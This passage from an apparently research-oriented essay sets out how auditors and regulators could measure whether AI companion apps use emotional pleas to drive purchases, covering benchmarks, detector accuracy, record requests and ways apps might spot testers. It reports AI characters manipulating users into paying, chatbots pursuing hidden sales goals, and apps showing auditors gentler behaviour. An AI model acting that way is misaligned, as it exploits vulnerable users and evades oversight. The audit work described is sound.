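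The regret question can help distinguish pressure from a service that people value. In the example, with 5,300 users per group, 212 of those who saw the appeals made a purchase, compared with 159 of those who didn't see them. Suppose 42 of the 212 later regret buying, compared with 16 of the 159. The appeals then produced 53 extra buyers and 26 extra people with regrets. If the appeals didn't change how anyone else felt about buying, about half of the people they persuaded wished they hadn't paid. An auditor who looked only at the average regret rate among buyers who saw the appeals, 20%, would miss this.

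### Ethics of testing on users

An experiment that removes a character's appeals is easier to defend than one that adds them. Users in the unchanged group get the app they would have had anyway, and the others see fewer appeals. Making a gentle character beg for money would expose users to the harm the experiment was meant to measure. De Freitas and colleagues ran their farewell experiments with approval from a university ethics board, but companies usually test their own products without such review.

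Consent is difficult because telling users exactly what the company is testing could change how they react. A reasonable compromise is to ask for general consent to research, have an independent board approve the plan, and explain the experiment afterwards. The company should exclude minors and anyone who has told the character about suicidal thoughts, and should remove sales pleas for them whatever the experiment finds. It should also offer refunds to buyers who say they regret a purchase made after an appeal, and stop the experiment early if the number of such buyers passes a limit set in advance.

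An outside audit raises smaller ethical problems. Brigham and colleagues kept talk of self-harm out of their scripts and bought no subscriptions, but auditors have to give the company some money to test paid features. On Linky, where human users and AI characters both send messages, testers also have to avoid telling a real person an invented story about a divorce.

### What existing tools measure

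Researchers have built several tests that could help with parts of this audit, but none of those in the table measures whether a character's expressed feelings make real users pay.

| Test | What it covers | Main result | Payment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | 14 general models, 660 prompts | Dark patterns in 48% of replies | None |
| Kaffee and colleagues | 4 general models, 368 prompts | All four encouraged companionship more than they set limits | None |
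| Jiang and colleagues | 15 models in customer-service chats | 12 used distress or money worries to push a hidden goal | Sales pushes, but no purchases |
| Brigham and colleagues | 30 companion apps, nine scripted messages | Pleas on leaving a chat in 2 apps | Offers, but no purchases |
| Rauh and colleagues | 5 companion apps, free and paid | 276 dark patterns and 61 displays of feelings or other inner states | The testers' own purchases |

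*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark. Its prompts are designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and "user retention" (fostering a sense of friendship with the user). It found user retention in 77% of the relevant replies. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a kind answer can count against the model. One prompt, for example, describes a terrible day and says "i could really use a friend right now". The models tested are also old by now, and the team couldn't test products with private system prompts, which is where a companion app would put its sales instructions.

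*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) covers companionship. It took 31 behaviours from Reddit posts, such as naming the chatbot or saying one loves it, and used language models to write prompts for each. Another model, Qwen-3, then rated four models' replies for traits such as human-like emotion and attempts to retain the user. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of the four to resist being treated as a person when users raised intimacy, but it set few limits when they described personal troubles. The retention label includes follow-up questions that keep a conversation going, so it would count "How was your interview?" as well as much needier messages. Longer replies were more likely to receive any of the labels.

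*CompanionBench* (2026) describes an interactive benchmark in Chinese and English that separates a companion's warmth from the substance of its help. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive. Separating warmth from substance would help an auditor avoid treating every warm character as manipulative.

Brigham and colleagues came closer to the sales process by testing real apps. From the 489 companion apps they identified in the Apple and Google stores, they tested the ten with the most reviews, ten others from the top 10%, and ten from the rest. Twelve of the 30 had levels, and three gave users currency for spending time in the app, including Anna AI Sweetheart, which gave a "gem" for every five minutes. In the seven apps where users could dress the companion, most or all of the clothes cost money. The team recorded whether each feature existed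 but not how often it appeared, and one researcher working alone labelled 25 of the apps.

The Dublin study of five apps, by Rauh and colleagues, is the best starting point for a new audit because its testers paid, cancelled and came back. Its labelling form records whether a screen shows the character having feelings, but not whether the same screen includes a request for money. The form does record when each pattern appears in the video, so the team might be able to go back and count how often the two occur together.

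Searching app reviews costs much less, but it finds some problems more reliably than others. When Rauh and colleagues searched for technical faults, an average of 13.6 of the 20 closest matches per app described one, compared with only about six for hidden information or unfairly presented choices. This is partly because of how the searches were worded, since few reviewers use terms like "choice architecture". Reviews can suggest which apps to audit first, but they can't show how common a problem is, and they mention a payment only when an unhappy customer brings it up.

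### Can a language model do the labelling?

Two people can label 400 windows in a few days, but not the millions of messages in a company's records. Jiang and colleagues report the most detailed recent results on automatic labelling for this kind of problem. They collected 619,600 chatbot replies and trained small language models to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The trained models were right 79% of the time when they read only the reply, and the best reached 83% when they also read the customer's message. General-purpose models given only instructions averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

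Automatic labels with 83% accuracy are good for choosing which windows people should check, but they are a poor basis for accusing a company. Suppose a detector correctly labels 83% of the windows with an appeal and 83% of those without one. In the earlier example, true rates of 30% and 12% would then appear as 37% and 25%, shrinking the gap from 18 points to 12. If appeals were rare, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. Among 1,000 windows, 90 of which contained an appeal, the detector would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag 155.

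The detectors were weakest on exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, which matter most in a companion audit. They missed between 14% and 30% of these replies, perhaps because comforting someone and exploiting them take many of the same words. They also did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training. A detector for companion apps would need training examples from those apps, including many replies that offer sincere-sounding comfort without trying to sell anything.

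Other results suggest similar caution. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an ensemble of three models looked for emotional distress after a conflict. With only instructions, it made no false alarms but found only 44% of the cases. With some examples to learn from, it found 67%, and 86% of its flags were correct. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reports that when three model judges rated replies as low, medium or high on Kaffee and colleagues' traits, all three gave different ratings in only about 1.57% of judgments. That figure doesn't measure their accuracy, because it leaves out cases in which two judges outvoted the third, and all three can agree and be wrong.

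A model's agreement with human labellers also varies by category. When Kran and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels with human ones, kappa was 0.90 for harmful content but only 0.27 for flattery. An audit team should test any labelling model on conversation windows that people have already labelled, and report the results for emotional appeals separately from those for easier categories.

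Even a perfect detector of appeals could not show who was responsible for them. When Jiang and colleagues told chatbots to hide their sales goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals did little better than chance at telling whether a sales push came from the company's instructions. Two people who tried the same task on 50 examples were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the detectors on hidden goals helped considerably, but a regulator with the power to demand the instructions can read them directly.

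### Records a regulator should request

In 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer general questions about how they make money from engagement. An auditor investigating one app needs the underlying records.

| Record | What to request | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instructions | Every version with its dates, plus notification templates | Whether someone told the character to sound needy or mention purchases |
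| Information sent to the model | Any balance, renewal date or subscription status included with a message | Whether the character could time a plea |
| Training signals | The definition of each label and the instructions to paid annotators | Whether purchases or continued chat raised a reply's score |
| Experiment logs | All tests of characters and offers, including abandoned ones | Whether the company knew that an appeal raised sales |
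| Payment events | The time and amount of each purchase, refund and cancellation | How often payments followed appeals |

The payment records are of little use unless the company can link them to the messages each user saw before paying. A code can replace the user's name, and the regulator may not need to read the conversations. The company could run an agreed labelling program on its own servers and hand over only the labels and times, plus a small sample for people to check. This would protect users who told the character things they never expected a government official to read.

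Experiment logs could be the most valuable item on the list. If the company ever tested pleas on a random group of customers, the results would separate the effect of pleas from that of attachment, which payment records alone can't do. The request should cover tests under any name, since the company might have filed this one under "tone" or "retention".

### Limits of an audit

An audit describes an app as it was on the test dates, and the company can change the model at any time. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-mini pushed the hidden goal in 66.9% of replies when openly told to, while the newer GPT-6.1-sol did so in 2.1% or fewer under every kind of instruction. Newer models weren't always better, though, as the latest Gemini model tested exploited customers' money worries the most. An app could therefore behave quite differently after switching suppliers. Testers should run the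 offer and comparison scripts on the same days, so that an update affects both, and repeat a smaller version of the audit every few months.

Fresh accounts also can't show how a character treats someone after a year of use. A team could keep test accounts going for months, but a scripted user never becomes attached, and its messages may not prompt the same behaviour as an attached user's. Long-term users could instead donate their chat histories. Chen and Hiniker gave participants 13 prompts for sharing screenshots of moments such as a bedtime conversation, and one person offered an entire chat history. If donors added their app-store receipts, researchers could see what characters said before purchases. People who choose which screenshots to share tend to pick striking ones, so complete histories are better for estimating how often characters pressure users.

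If an app learns which appeals work on each user, two test accounts that follow the same script may receive different appeals after a week. Reporting these differences is useful because an average could hide an app that pleads constantly with a few users and not at all with the rest.

A company could also detect the testers and show them a gentler character. Twenty new phones that send identical messages at regular intervals are easy to spot. Testers can vary their wording, type at a human pace and open accounts over several weeks. They can also compare their results with chat histories donated by ordinary users. If ordinary users receive far more pleas than the test accounts do, the company may be detecting the testers, or the app may plead more with people who have used it longer. A regulator could help distinguish the two by checking the company's message records to see whether ordinary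 accounts of the same age received pleas that the testers didn't.
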